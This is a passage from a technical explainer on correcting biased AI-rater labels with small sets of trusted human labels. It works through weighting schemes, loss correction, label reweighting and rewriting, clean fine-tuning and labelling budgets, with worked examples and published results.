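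The condition is less relevant to close contests between two systems, where the score is a win rate near 50% and almost any useful rater is right more often than that. But if the rater's errors are equally common in both directions, ρ is twice its accuracy minus one, so a rater that is 80% accurate has a ρ² of 0.36 and multiplies the value of the human labels by about 1.6. To double their value, it would need to be just over 85% accurate. In the 200-label example, the rater is right about 81% of the answers and only 65% of them are good, so the theorem doesn't apply there either, but the factor is still only 1.5.

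Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, when developers can train a specialised rater, or when a strong rater judges a cheap, weak model. Developers can also use methods the theorem doesn't cover, by choosing which items people label or by accepting some bias in return for less variance.

### Labelling uncertain items more often

Human labels are most useful where the size of the gap is hard to predict. If the rater is almost always right about one kind of answer, a few labels are enough to confirm this, and people can spend more time on the rest. The answers with human labels are then no longer typical, so each one has to count in proportion to the number of answers it represents. If answer i has a known probability π_i of being selected, the corrected score is

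(mean AI label on the N answers) − (1/N) × sum of (f_i − Y_i)/π_i over the labelled answers.

If an answer with a 1-in-80 chance of selection is selected, its gap counts 80 times. On average, each answer contributes π_i × (f_i − Y_i)/π_i, which equals its gap, so the correction is unbiased for any set of probabilities as long as none is zero. Statisticians have long used this kind of weighting for surveys and missing data.

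Suppose that in the running example the rater is uncertain about 4,000 of the 10,000 answers and confident about the other 6,000. Among the uncertain ones, it wrongly passes 1,400 and wrongly fails 200, an average gap of 30 points. Among the confident ones, it wrongly passes 300 and wrongly fails none, a gap of 5 points. The gap over all 10,000 answers is still 15 points, and the true score is 65%. The developers can afford 200 human labels:

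| Answers that people label | Average gap measured (points) | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 15 | 65% |
| 200 uncertain | 30 | 50% |
| 125 uncertain and 75 confident, unweighted | 20.6 | 59.4% |
| 125 uncertain and 75 confident, weighted | 15 | 65% |

In the last row, each uncertain answer counts 32 times and each confident one 80 times. The standard error is about 2.5 points, compared with 2.9 for random sampling. Random sampling would need about 270 labels to reach 2.5 points. This improvement assumes that the rater's confidence reflects its chance of being wrong. If it doesn't, the unequal weights can make the estimate less precise than one from a simple random sample.

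Labelling only the uncertain answers and treating the confident ones as correct would miss the 300 confident mistakes and give a score of 68%. Systematic error makes this a serious risk, because a rater that favours long answers may favour them confidently. The selection probabilities for confident answers shouldn't be tiny either. In the weighted design, one confident mistake already moves the estimate by 0.8 points, and smaller probabilities would increase that effect.

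Arawjo's simulations suggest that the correction is robust when items are sampled randomly. Across nine corrected statistical tests, each run on 2,046 combinations of rater bias, noise, sample size and data type, the rate of false findings stayed near the intended 5%. The tests did worse when items were not chosen randomly. Mild departures from randomness affected paired tests least. These tests compare two systems on the same items, so the selection probably distorts both systems' gaps in a similar way and some of the distortion cancels. Arawjo recommends using paired tests and disclosing the problem when random selection is impossible. Weighting can't correct a sample if the selection probabilities are unknown. The package tests whether the labelled items look representative, but this test can miss a skewed sample.

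*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version of the same idea. The method sorts answers into equal-sized groups by the rater's confidence, gives more human labels to the groups where the labels are less certain, and estimates each group's failure rate separately. The overall rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by group size, which serves the same purpose as weighting individual answers.

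### Assuming limits on the rater's errors

Shen and colleagues mainly propose constrained maximum likelihood, which estimates the share of bad answers and the AI rater's two error rates by choosing the values that together best fit all the human and AI labels, while keeping both error rates within set bounds.

If developers knew these rates exactly, the variance of an estimate based on the human labels alone would be divided by 1 + (N/n)ρ². In the running example that factor is about 17.6, so the 200 human labels would give an estimate as precise as one from about 3,500 human labels alone. With PPI++ they are equivalent to only about 300, because it has to estimate the rater's errors from the same 200 labels.

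But if the developers assumed that the rater catches 56% of bad answers when it really catches 51%, the estimated score would be about three points too high. The standard error would be only 0.8 points, so the estimate would look more accurate than it is. Collecting more labels of both kinds in the same proportion wouldn't remove the error. When bad answers are rare, as they often are for modern models, a wrong assumption about the rater's accuracy on good answers matters more, because it affects most of the answers.

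Shen and colleagues therefore use ranges calculated from the trusted labels. In the example, the rater caught 36 of 70 bad answers, so their default 75% interval would let the catch rate vary from about 45% to 58%. Using ranges is cautious, but it uses the same labels twice and adds no outside knowledge. A 75% interval will also miss the true rate about a quarter of the time. Their theory covers only fixed values for the rates, so the support for ranges comes from experiments.

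In those experiments, the constraints reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. One test estimated how often a small model misclassified toxic comments, and another estimated how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses. A 9% reduction has about the same effect as adding 10% more human labels, or 20 labels in the running example. Adding the confidence groups increased the reduction to about 23% on the toxic comments and more than 30% on the unsafe responses when labels were scarce. Most of the benefit therefore came from treating confident and uncertain answers separately. For a developer who needs a trustworthy margin of error, the constraints alone seem to offer only a small gain for the risk of bias.

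### Learning only from approved examples

Sometimes people record only the outputs they approve of. An editor might save good answers and ignore the rest, which leaves a set of trusted positives and a large pool of unlabelled answers, some good and some bad. Learning from such data is called positive-unlabelled learning.

Approved examples alone can't correct an average score without some further assumption. Suppose the developers in the running example had kept only the 130 answers that people passed. They would know that the rater passes 96.9% of good answers, but not how often it passes bad ones. If it rejects every bad answer, its overall pass rate of 80% implies that about 83% of answers are good. If it rejects only 20% of bad answers, the same pass rate implies that no answers are good.

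*Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents PUAudit, a method for correcting an AI rater's choices between two responses. A reward model, which PUAudit leaves unchanged, turns each response into a list of numbers. Subtracting the loser's list from the winner's gives a direction in which the winner is supposedly better. People have confirmed the winner in some comparisons, and the AI rater alone chose it in the others. PUAudit assumes that correct verdicts have directions close to the confirmed ones. It matches a fixed share of the unconfirmed directions to the confirmed ones, keeping the total distance between them as small as possible, a technique called partial optimal transport. If a comparison gets a weak match or none, PUAudit reverses the AI rater's verdict.

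This method's guarantee holds only if genuine improvements point in roughly the same direction and mistaken verdicts point clearly elsewhere. The matched share must also be no larger than the true share of correct verdicts, which nobody knows in advance. If the reward model responds strongly to length, a mistaken preference for a long answer could look like a genuine improvement, and the method would not correct it. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the confirmed comparisons are typical of all correct verdicts. This is hard to reconcile with their premise that people tend to review fluent or important outputs and skip the weaker ones.

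PUAudit reportedly brought verdicts closer to human preferences and made them less sensitive to how a response was presented. Unlike PPI++ and constrained maximum likelihood, it can reverse individual preferences. But without a random sample that includes human rejections, developers can't tell how many of its reversals were right.

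## How do training methods use a small trusted set to correct noisy labels?

Noisy-label methods deal with the rater's bias during training, because correcting an average score leaves the wrong labels in place. With a small trusted set, developers can adjust the loss for the rater's error rates, give each noisy label its own weight, rewrite the noisy labels, or train first on the unchanged noisy labels and then on the trusted ones. Researchers developed these techniques before AI raters were common, mostly for classifying images and short texts. Newer papers apply them to preference labels and to rewards from automated raters.

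### Building the error rates into the loss

Suppose people compare 200 pairs of answers. They prefer the longer answer in 100 pairs, and the AI rater agrees on 95 of these. They prefer the shorter answer in the other 100, and the rater agrees on only 60. The confusion matrix is:

| | AI rater picks longer | AI rater picks shorter |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer longer | 95% | 5% |
| People prefer shorter | 40% | 60% |

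On a much larger set of pairs, the rater picks the longer answer 67% of the time. If θ is the true share of pairs in which the longer answer is better, then

0.67 = 0.95θ + 0.40(1 − θ),

so θ is 0.27/0.55, or about 49%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction again. Because each error rate comes from only 100 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 59%.

Loss correction uses the same equation to train a model. Let p be the model's probability that the longer answer is better. Ordinary training compares p directly with the AI labels. Loss correction first converts p into the probability that the rater would pick the longer answer,

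q = 0.95p + 0.40(1 − p),

and computes the loss from q. It is −log q if the rater picked the longer answer and −log(1 − q) if it picked the shorter one. For pairs where the rater picks the longer answer 67% of the time, the loss is lowest when q is 0.67, which means that p is 0.49. The individual labels don't change, but the model learns the right rate from them. A reward model trained without the correction would learn a gap of log(0.67/0.33), or 0.71, in favour of length. With the correction, the gap is −0.04.

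Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, developed this approach for any number of labels and called it Gold Loss Correction. They start by training a classifier on the noisy labels, so that it predicts which label the noisy source would give to any item. They run it on the trusted items whose true label is i and average its probabilities, which gives row i of an estimated matrix Ĉ. They then train a new classifier g to minimise

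sum of ℓ(g(x), y) over the trusted items + sum of ℓ(Ĉᵀg(x), ỹ) over the noisy items,

where ℓ is the usual classification loss, y is a trusted label and ỹ is a noisy one. Ĉᵀg(x) is the same calculation as q above, written for several labels.

With an AI rater, developers can skip the first classifier, have the rater judge the trusted pairs, and count its mistakes. If they do use a classifier, they need its probabilities, because Hendrycks and colleagues found that a matrix built from only the classifier's most likely label was highly biased. In the example, a classifier that gave "longer" a probability of 40% would always choose "shorter", so the rater's 40% error rate would appear as zero.

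### What a single matrix misses

The matrix above can represent a length bias because its labels are "longer" and "shorter". Preference data usually record whether the first or second answer won, and a matrix with those labels does not show the bias. In the example, if the answers are in random order, both error rates in that matrix are 22.5%. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, separate error rates for the two positions are equivalent to a single flip rate.

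Robust DPO, a loss correction for preference labels, assumes a single flip rate ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

[(1 − ε) L(y_w, y_l) − ε L(y_l, y_w)] / (1 − 2ε),

where L(y_w, y_l) is the DPO loss for the label as recorded and L(y_l, y_w) is the loss for the opposite label. The formula breaks down as ε approaches 0.5, when the labels carry no information. For a rater that favours length, it can also make the bias worse. With ε at 0.225, it treats the rater's 67% as a diluted version of a stronger preference, and trains the model towards (0.67 − 0.225)/0.55, or 81%. The true figure is 49%.

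Even a matrix with the right labels fails if the rater's error rate varies from pair to pair. Suppose the longer answer is slightly longer in half the pairs and much longer in the rest. When the shorter answer is better, the rater wrongly picks the longer one 20% of the time if it is slightly longer and 60% of the time if it is much longer. The average is still 40%, so the matrix is the same as before.

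| | Slightly longer | Much longer | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is truly better | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| AI rater picks it | 57% | 77% | 67% |
| After correction with one matrix | 31% | 68% | 49% |

The correction is right on average but wrong for every individual pair. Because it divides by 0.55, it also widens the difference between the two kinds of pair from 20 points to 37. A model trained this way would learn to avoid slightly longer answers and write much longer ones. Developers could estimate a separate matrix for each kind of pair, but they would soon have too few trusted labels for each one. Dividing 200 pairs among four ranges of length and three topics leaves about 17 for each matrix.

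Real errors vary this much. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of automated checkers in reinforcement learning in *Checking the Checkers*. In one study, a checker rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

Errors in labels from language models have some structure that a matrix can represent. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compared labels from Llama-3-70b with artificial noise at a similar overall rate, using a dataset of relationships between words. The accuracy of Llama's labels varied more from class to class, and its mistakes tended to be between related classes. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) also found that mistakes were concentrated on a few plausible alternatives, but these mistakes also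 depended on the item, and classifiers were less robust to them than to artificial noise.

### Correcting a reward during training

In reinforcement learning, the AI rater's verdict can serve directly as the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adapt loss correction to pass/fail rewards. If ρ₀ is the share of bad answers that pass and ρ₁ the share of good answers that fail, their backward correction replaces each reward R with

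(R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

For the rater that passed 96.9% of good answers and 48.6% of bad ones, the corrected score is about 1.1 for a pass and about −1.0 for a fail. Good answers then average 1 and bad answers average 0, as they would with a perfect rater.

This correction has no effect if developers apply it too early. A common training method, group relative policy optimization, takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for answers to the same prompt, and divides by their standard deviation. That cancels any correction that only shifts and rescales the rewards, so Cai and colleagues insert the corrected values later in the calculation. They also propose a forward correction, which gives each accepted answer a value of ρ₁ and each rejected answer ρ₁ − 1. Good answers then average zero and bad ones average less than zero. The forward correction needs only ρ₁, which they estimate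 during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a second language model. People could check these answers instead.

The estimate needs updating because the model's answers change as it learns. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. A matrix estimated at the start of training could therefore be badly wrong by the end.

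Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas correct only the average when errors depend on an answer's content. Gupta and Joshi report that forward correction failed on wrong labels that followed the trained model's own errors, even with the true error rates. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses about a hundred labels to remove an AI rater's bias and make its probabilities match how often it is right, then uses those probabilities as a reward. The probabilities were no longer reliable on maths problems that the trained model mostly failed.

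### Giving each noisy label a weight

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, avoid describing the errors at all. Their method, L2R, gives each noisy example i a weight w_i and looks for the weights that produce the best model on the trusted examples. If f_i(θ) is the loss on noisy example i for a model with parameters θ, the aim is to choose non-negative weights that minimise

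average trusted loss at θ*(w), where θ*(w) minimises the sum of w_i f_i(θ).

An exact solution would require training a whole model for every set of weights. L2R instead chooses new weights at each training step:

1. Take a batch of noisy examples and compute each one's gradient, which shows how learning from that example would change the model's parameters.
2. Compute the average gradient for the trusted examples.
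3. Multiply each noisy gradient by the trusted one (as a dot product). If the result is positive, use it as the weight. If it is negative, set the weight to zero.
4. Scale the weights to add up to one, and update the model using the weighted examples.

A noisy label affects training only if learning from it would also reduce the loss on the trusted labels. The extra calculations make training take about three times as long.

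Suppose a model learns only one number, the probability that the longer answer is better, and has reached 67%, the rate at which the AI rater favours the longer answer. In the 200 trusted pairs, the longer answer is better 50% of the time, so L2R gives zero weight to every label favouring the longer answer, even the correct ones. Only labels favouring the shorter answer count until the model's probability falls to 50%. The model has then learned nothing from the AI labels that the trusted set didn't already show. The AI labels can help only in a richer model, where they provide examples of many features that few trusted labels cover.

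L2R also needs a trusted set with the right mix of labels. If the developers in the example had deliberately collected 100 pairs of each kind, the 50% would reflect their choice, and L2R would still train the model towards it. Loss correction doesn't have this problem, because it estimates each error rate separately.

Unlike a single matrix, weights can vary with any feature of an item. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, prove that ideal weights would make DPO learn the same preferences from noisy labels as from clean ones. If the rater picks the longer answer with probability q, and labels for the longer and shorter answers have weights g⁺ and g⁻, DPO learns a reward gap of

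log(q/(1 − q)) + log(g⁺/g⁻).

Correcting the rater in the table above means giving a label that favors the longer answer 0.73 times the weight of one that favors the shorter answer when the difference in length is slight, and 0.29 times when it is large. The longer answer then gets 49% of the weighted labels in both kinds of pair.

The proof assumes that someone can find these weights, which requires enough trusted pairs of each kind. Weights also can't reverse a label. If the rater always picked the much longer answer, no labels would favor the shorter one, so no choice of weights could correct the bias.

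### Rewriting the labels

*Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning* (Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais, 2019) introduced meta label correction (MLC), which can reverse labels. MLC trains a correction network alongside the main model. The network takes an item's features and noisy label and produces a new label as a set of probabilities. In the length example, an ideal network would turn the verdict "longer is better" into an 82% probability that the longer answer is better when it is slightly longer, and a 60% probability when it is much longer.

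The developers don't know the right label for the noisy items, so they judge the correction network by how well it teaches the main model. If g_α is the correction network and f_w the main model, they choose α to minimise

average trusted loss ℓ(y, f_w(x)), where w minimises the average of ℓ(g_α(x, ỹ), f_w(x)) over the noisy items.

The main model takes a few training steps on labels rewritten by the correction network, and the method measures the model's loss on trusted examples. It works backwards through those steps to find how changing the correction network would have reduced that loss. Some of the trusted examples also train the main model directly, because the rewritten labels are uncertain.

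MLC can represent errors that depend on both the true label and the item, as long as the item's features show the difference. But in the text experiments, it had only 400 to 1,000 trusted labels from which to learn this dependence, and its correction network had more than a million parameters. Most of the tests also used artificial errors that depended only on the true label. The one dataset with natural errors, a collection of clothing images, came with 50,000 trusted labels. These experiments therefore don't show that a few hundred trusted labels are enough to learn a bias that depends on content.

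A recent related method, *PLC-DPO* (2026), estimates the probability that each preference label is wrong and corrects the label accordingly. After the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in their training data, the average estimate was 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for the rest. A randomly chosen flipped pair had the higher estimate about 73% of the time, so the estimates did not separate many flipped labels from correct ones. On 8,000 pairs without added flips, the estimates also helped predict where an independent reward model would disagree with the label. This is only weak evidence that those labels were wrong, because the reward model may have its own biases.

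### Finishing on the trusted labels

In clean fine-tuning, developers first train a model on the noisy labels as if they were correct, then continue training it on the trusted labels alone. Both stages use the ordinary loss. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, call the second stage continuous fine-tuning. They also use the trusted labels during the first stage to choose the training settings and decide when to stop.

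Stopping training early helps because a pretrained language model tends to learn the general pattern in noisy labels before it learns their errors. Zhu and colleagues observed this in a model pretrained on a large amount of text, but not in versions pretrained on far less. Their noisy labels came mostly from simple rules, such as keyword patterns. A preference for longer answers may be as easy to learn as the true pattern, so early stopping might not keep the model from learning it.

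The second stage doesn't assume a particular kind of error, so it can correct any bias that the trusted labels contradict, provided that the model generalises from those cases to others. When Zhu and colleagues varied how often the trusted labels agreed with the noisy ones, performance was best at about 50% agreement and fell substantially above 70%.

The rater in the example agrees with people on 77.5% of the trusted pairs, so only 45 of the 200 contradict it. If developers trained on just those 45, the model would learn that shorter answers are better 89% of the time, because people preferred the shorter answer in 40 of them. To include more disagreements without creating a new bias, developers would need to weight each pair according to how likely they were to select it, as they would when correcting an average score.

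### How many trusted labels the methods need

The original experiments used trusted sets of very different sizes:

| Method | Task | Trusted labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss correction | Film reviews, 2 classes | About 390 (smallest test) | About 7,400 |
| L2R | Images, 10 classes | 100 or 1,000 | About 50,000 |
| MLC | News, reviews and questions, 4–10 classes | 400–1,000 | 119,600 to about 3 million |
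| Clean fine-tuning | Text classification | 5–50 per class | 1,749–96,000 |

Researchers chose these numbers, and they are not minimum requirements. The number of trusted items needed for loss correction depends mainly on the size of the matrix. Two possible labels require two error rates, which can be roughly estimated from a few hundred trusted items, while ten labels require 90. Hendrycks and colleagues tested how much the accuracy of the estimated matrix mattered, using images with 100 classes and about 25 trusted images per class. Replacing the estimated matrix with the true one improved their error measure by only 0.96 percentage points. However, they had created the errors from a fixed matrix, so the result is weak evidence about raters whose errors vary from item to item.

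L2R stopped improving after about 100 trusted images in one test, but the labeling error in that test was very simple. Ren and colleagues had changed 40% of the labels to the same wrong class, a pattern that a few trusted images can reveal. Correcting a bias that affects only an unusual kind of answer requires enough trusted examples of that kind, whichever method developers use. For clean fine-tuning, it matters more whether the noisy labels still help once there are enough trusted ones to train on.

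### Replacing the trusted set

Several recent methods are designed to work without trusted labels. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) evaluates its corrections on a separate set of noisy labels. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) automatically selects labels that look clean, trains a model on them, and uses that model to estimate the confusion matrix. Qu and colleagues choose weights that keep the model's preference between two answers stable when they translate the prompt into Chinese and back.

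These substitutes are more plausible for random errors than for systematic ones. Random flips in a separate noisy set make every model look worse, but they don't favour a model with a particular bias. If an AI rater that preferred long answers labelled that set, a model with the same preference would score best. Translating the prompt wouldn't expose the bias either, because the answers would stay the same length.

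The reported tests don't settle this question. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* reports results on images with 80% symmetric noise, and Qu and colleagues flip preference labels at random. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) also flips labels artificially, at rates of 20% and 40%. Zhu and colleagues did test labels produced by rules, whose errors are often systematic. When they chose training settings using the noisy labels instead of trusted ones, their models were no better than models with randomly chosen settings.

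## What do noisy labels add once a model is trained on the trusted ones?

Most methods in the previous section need trusted labels, and developers who have them could train on those alone. Any claim that noisy labels help therefore needs a control in which the same model is trained only on the same trusted labels. On language tasks with few classes, a control trained on only about ten trusted labels per class has often matched elaborate noisy-label methods. Noisy labels add most when developers have almost no trusted labels for some of what the model has to learn.

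The earlier example with 200 trusted labels shows why the advantage fades. The AI rater's pass rate was 15 points too high, and more AI labels would not change that. The typical error of an average from n human labels is √(0.65 × 0.35/n), which falls to 15 points at about n = 10. The human average is likely to be closer to the truth than the AI average only with more labels than that. A classifier has to learn much more than one average, so it needs more labels, but the trade-off is similar.

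*Few-Shot Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection with LLMs* (2025) reports such a ceiling for classifiers trained on a language model's labels. As more of these labels were added, performance leveled off well below what accurate labels could achieve. Classifiers trained on a small set of accurate labels nearly matched that level, and those trained on twice as many exceeded it.

### The control on eight datasets

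Zhu and colleagues ran the control on eight English datasets. Six were for classification, such as sorting news by topic or reviews by sentiment, and two were for finding names in text. The noisy labels came mostly from simple rules, and their accuracy on the classification datasets ranged from 55% to 81%. The researchers trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, in five ways: ordinary training on the noisy labels, the reweighting method L2R, the label-correction method MLC, and two self-training methods, BOND and COSINE, in which a model learns partly from its own predictions.

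Earlier papers had reported good results for noisy-label methods, but they had used clean validation sets to choose settings, decide when to stop training or compute weights. The validation sets for these eight datasets contained between 178 and 12,000 trusted labels. When Zhu and colleagues trained directly on those labels, the resulting model beat every noisy-label method in almost all cases.

The next experiment removed the trusted labels. A model trained on noisy labels is only worth having if it is more accurate than the rules that produced them, since developers could otherwise run the rules on new items. The same is true of an AI rater, if running it is cheap enough. Without trusted labels for choosing the settings, none of the methods was clearly more accurate than the rules. L2R and MLC can't run without a validation set.

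A few trusted labels were enough for the methods to work, and adding more usually stopped helping much at around 30 per class. But training on the trusted labels was a better use of them unless there were very few. With fewer than five per class, COSINE, one of the best noisy-label methods, was more accurate than the control. With ten per class, a version of the control that trains only a small number of added parameters beat COSINE on three of four text-classification tasks. To beat COSINE on tasks that involved relations between words, the control needed 10 to 20 per class. For finding names, it needed 50 labelled sentences on one dataset and 400 on the other, which is only 0.3% of the noisily labelled sentences that COSINE used.

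This comparison favours the control in one respect, because COSINE used the trusted labels only to choose settings. Zhu and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned three of the methods on the trusted labels. Ordinary training on noisy labels gained the most and roughly matched or beat L2R and COSINE on every task. With 50 trusted labels per class, training on noisy labels first improved on the control by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

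Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, dispute how far these results generalise, but they reproduced them on the six classification tasks:

| Dataset (classes) | 5 per class: trusted alone | 5 per class: noisy, then trusted | 50 per class: trusted alone | 50 per class: noisy, then trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (4) | 76.9% | 82.0% | 87.5% | 87.1% |
| Yelp (2) | 76.7% | 91.5% | 94.7% | 94.3% |
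| IMDb (2) | 63.0% | 79.4% | 86.8% | 88.9% |
| TREC (6) | 60.3% | 81.5% | 91.1% | 91.0% |
| SemEval (9) | 74.7% | 86.8% | 85.5% | 91.6% |
| ChemProt (10) | 42.0% | 57.3% | 70.7% | 73.7% |

The noisy labels add 5 to 21 points when there are five trusted labels per class. With 50 per class, they add nothing on three datasets and 2 to 6 points on the others. SemEval, where the gain is largest, has only about 20 trusted labels per class, so its last two figures come from fewer trusted labels than the heading indicates.

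The control in these experiments is also weaker than it could be. Zhu and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset and described the results as a lower bound. They cite earlier work that reached 85.9% on AGNews by putting four labelled examples in a language model's prompt. COSINE needed 20 trusted labels and all the noisy ones to reach 84.2%.

### Trusted labels that contradict the noisy ones

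A model trained on noisy labels learns some of their systematic errors. A trusted label that matches the noisy one does not correct these errors, and may strengthen them if the noisy label is right for the wrong reason. For example, if a rule labels every review containing "beautiful" as positive, ten reviews that contain the word and have trusted positive labels will support the rule.

This would explain why Zhu and colleagues found, in the test described earlier, that clean fine-tuning worked less well when more than 70% of the trusted labels matched the noisy ones. It still worked fairly well on most datasets, though not on TREC, when every trusted label contradicted the noisy one.

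Many AI raters are more accurate than these rules. If a rater is right 90% of the time, about 180 of 200 randomly chosen trusted labels will agree with it, well above the 70% level. The model would have to learn all of the rater's systematic errors from the other 20. If half of the rater's mistakes came from favouring long answers and the rest from several other causes, the model would have about ten examples of the length bias and only a few for each other cause. Clean fine-tuning might still work, because a more accurate rater also leaves less to correct. Zhu and colleagues varied the trusted set but not the accuracy of the noisy labels, so their results don't show whether it would.

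### Tasks with more classes

Zhang and colleagues argue that noisy labels seemed useless because the standard datasets were too easy. Most have few classes of similar size and need no specialist knowledge, and some have poorly written rules. Their benchmark, BOXWRENCH, uses harder tasks and measures the crossover point. This is the number of trusted labels at which the control catches up with the better of two alternatives, training on noisy labels alone or training on them and then fine-tuning on trusted labels.

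On four of the six older datasets, the crossover point was below 200 labels. It was above 1,000 on Banking77 (customers' questions to a bank, sorted into 77 types) and Amazon31 (product reviews, sorted into 31 categories). On Claude9 (sentences from websites' terms of service; the name is unrelated to Anthropic's model), the control never caught up, even with all 200 available trusted labels.

Much of the disagreement comes from counting total labels instead of labels per class. A thousand labels for Banking77 is only 13 per class:

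| Task | Trusted labels | Average per class | Trusted alone | Noisy, then trusted | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 63 | 0.8 | 23.6% | 56.5% | 32.9 |
| Banking77 | 250 | 3.2 | 57.1% | 75.2% | 18.1 |
| Banking77 | 500 | 6.5 | 75.2% | 82.2% | 7.0 |
| Banking77 | 1,000 | 13 | 84.9% | 86.5% | 1.6 |
| Amazon31 | 363 | 12 | 66.0% | 68.5% | 2.5 |
| Amazon31 | 1,451 | 47 | 73.6% | 74.3% | 0.7 |
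| Amazon31 | 5,805 | 187 | 79.0% | 79.2% | 0.2 |

At about 12 trusted labels per class, the noisy labels add around two points on both tasks, and at 47 per class they add less than one. This is close to what Zhu and colleagues found. The table also shows a weakness of the crossover point as a measure. Amazon31 has a crossover point in the thousands because a gain of 0.2 points still counts.

The table also shows how many trusted labels the noisy ones save. On Banking77, 63 trusted labels plus the noisy ones give about the same accuracy as 250 trusted labels alone, a fourfold saving. With 250 trusted labels plus the noisy ones, the saving is only twofold.

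Class imbalance has a similar effect to having many classes. Over 90% of the sentences in Claude9 contain no unfair term, and the rest contain one of eight types. A random set of 200 trusted labels would therefore include fewer than 20 unfair sentences, or about two of each type, which is too few for the control to learn from. Both methods scored about 91% on overall accuracy, which hides this problem as it did for raters that approve almost everything. The noisy labels raised macro-F1, which weights every class equally and accounts for both false detections and missed cases, from 0.347 to 0.582.

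Specialist knowledge probably explains part of that gain. A law student wrote the rules for Claude9 after inspecting only 24 labelled sentences, so the rules contained legal knowledge that the trusted labels could not have supplied. But Claude9 differs from the older datasets in both subject and imbalance, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

The effect of better rules is easier to isolate in ChemProt, a dataset of interactions between chemicals and proteins, because Zhang and colleagues rewrote its rules while keeping the data the same. With advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience, they raised the share of covered items that the rules labelled correctly from 55% to 63%. The crossover point measured by F1 rose from about 800 labels to about 1,600. The gain in accuracy was smaller. With 803 trusted labels, training first on the new noisy labels gave 77.8%, compared with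 77.3% for the control.

ChemProt also shows that the number of classes doesn't fully explain where the crossover point falls. It has only ten classes, so a crossover point of 800 to 1,600 means 80 to 160 trusted labels per class. AI feedback often has just two labels, such as pass and fail, which makes it similar to the easy datasets in that respect, but the trusted set also has to cover the topics, lengths and many other features that can affect whether an answer is good.

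### Uncounted trusted labels

A fair control should receive every trusted label that the noisy-label method used at any stage. In BOXWRENCH, this includes the labels that people studied while writing the rules, of which there were 250 for Banking77. With 250 other trusted labels for training, adding noisy labels seemed to raise accuracy from 57.1% to 75.2%, but a control trained on all 500 trusted labels also scores 75.2%. With 500 trusted labels for training, the noisy-label method scores 82.2%, while a control trained on all 750 would score about 81%, by interpolation.

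The same adjustment would make little difference on Claude9, where the rules required only 24 labelled examples. Reused rules can also save labels. Zhang and colleagues translated Chinese and Japanese voice assistant requests into English, then applied English rules to them. The crossover points were above 1,000 labels, and nobody had to write rules in either language.

The count of trusted labels should also include those that developers use to tune an AI rater or choose between raters, and those that some training methods need for choosing their settings. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) describes a method that ignores part of the training signal according to the kind of mistake a language model is likely to have made. The method improved F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 points on each of four datasets. But no single setting worked for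 all four, and developers need a small set of clean labels to find out which mistakes are most common. Developers who label such a set should check whether training on it would bring a similar gain.

The control, a model trained only on the trusted labels, shows whether the noisy labels add anything. To test whether an elaborate method adds anything, developers also need to compare it with a model trained normally on the noisy labels and then fine-tuned on the trusted ones. Zhu and colleagues recommend including this baseline whenever a method uses extra clean data. They also recommend reporting how many trusted labels the control needs to match the method, so that readers can judge whether the noisy labels were worth collecting.

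### Dividing a labelling budget

When both kinds of label cost money, adding noisy labels means buying fewer trusted ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using labels written by a model. They built on Burns and colleagues (2023), who found that a strong pretrained model can become more accurate than the weaker model whose labels it learns from, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues trained on unreliable labels, often less than 90% accurate, but did not test spending part of the budget on fewer, better ones.

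In the main experiments, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small model, wrote the noisy labels, and Llama-3 8B learned from them. The trusted labels came in a second stage, as in clean fine-tuning. Mallen and Belrose set the price of a trusted label at one notional dollar and that of a noisy label at ten cents, and counted the labels used to decide when to stop training as part of the budget. Averaged over three tasks that test common sense and reading, the best choices were:

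| Budget | Best share of noisy labels | Approximate purchase | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | All | 650 noisy | 70% |
| $257 | 0.9 | 1,220 noisy, 135 trusted | 77% |
| $1,025 | 0.3 | 420 noisy, 980 trusted | 82% |
| $4,097 | None | 4,097 trusted | 87% |

With a budget of $257, noisy labels make up 90% of the labels but slightly less than half of the spending. With $1,025, they make up 30% of the labels and only about 4% of the spending.

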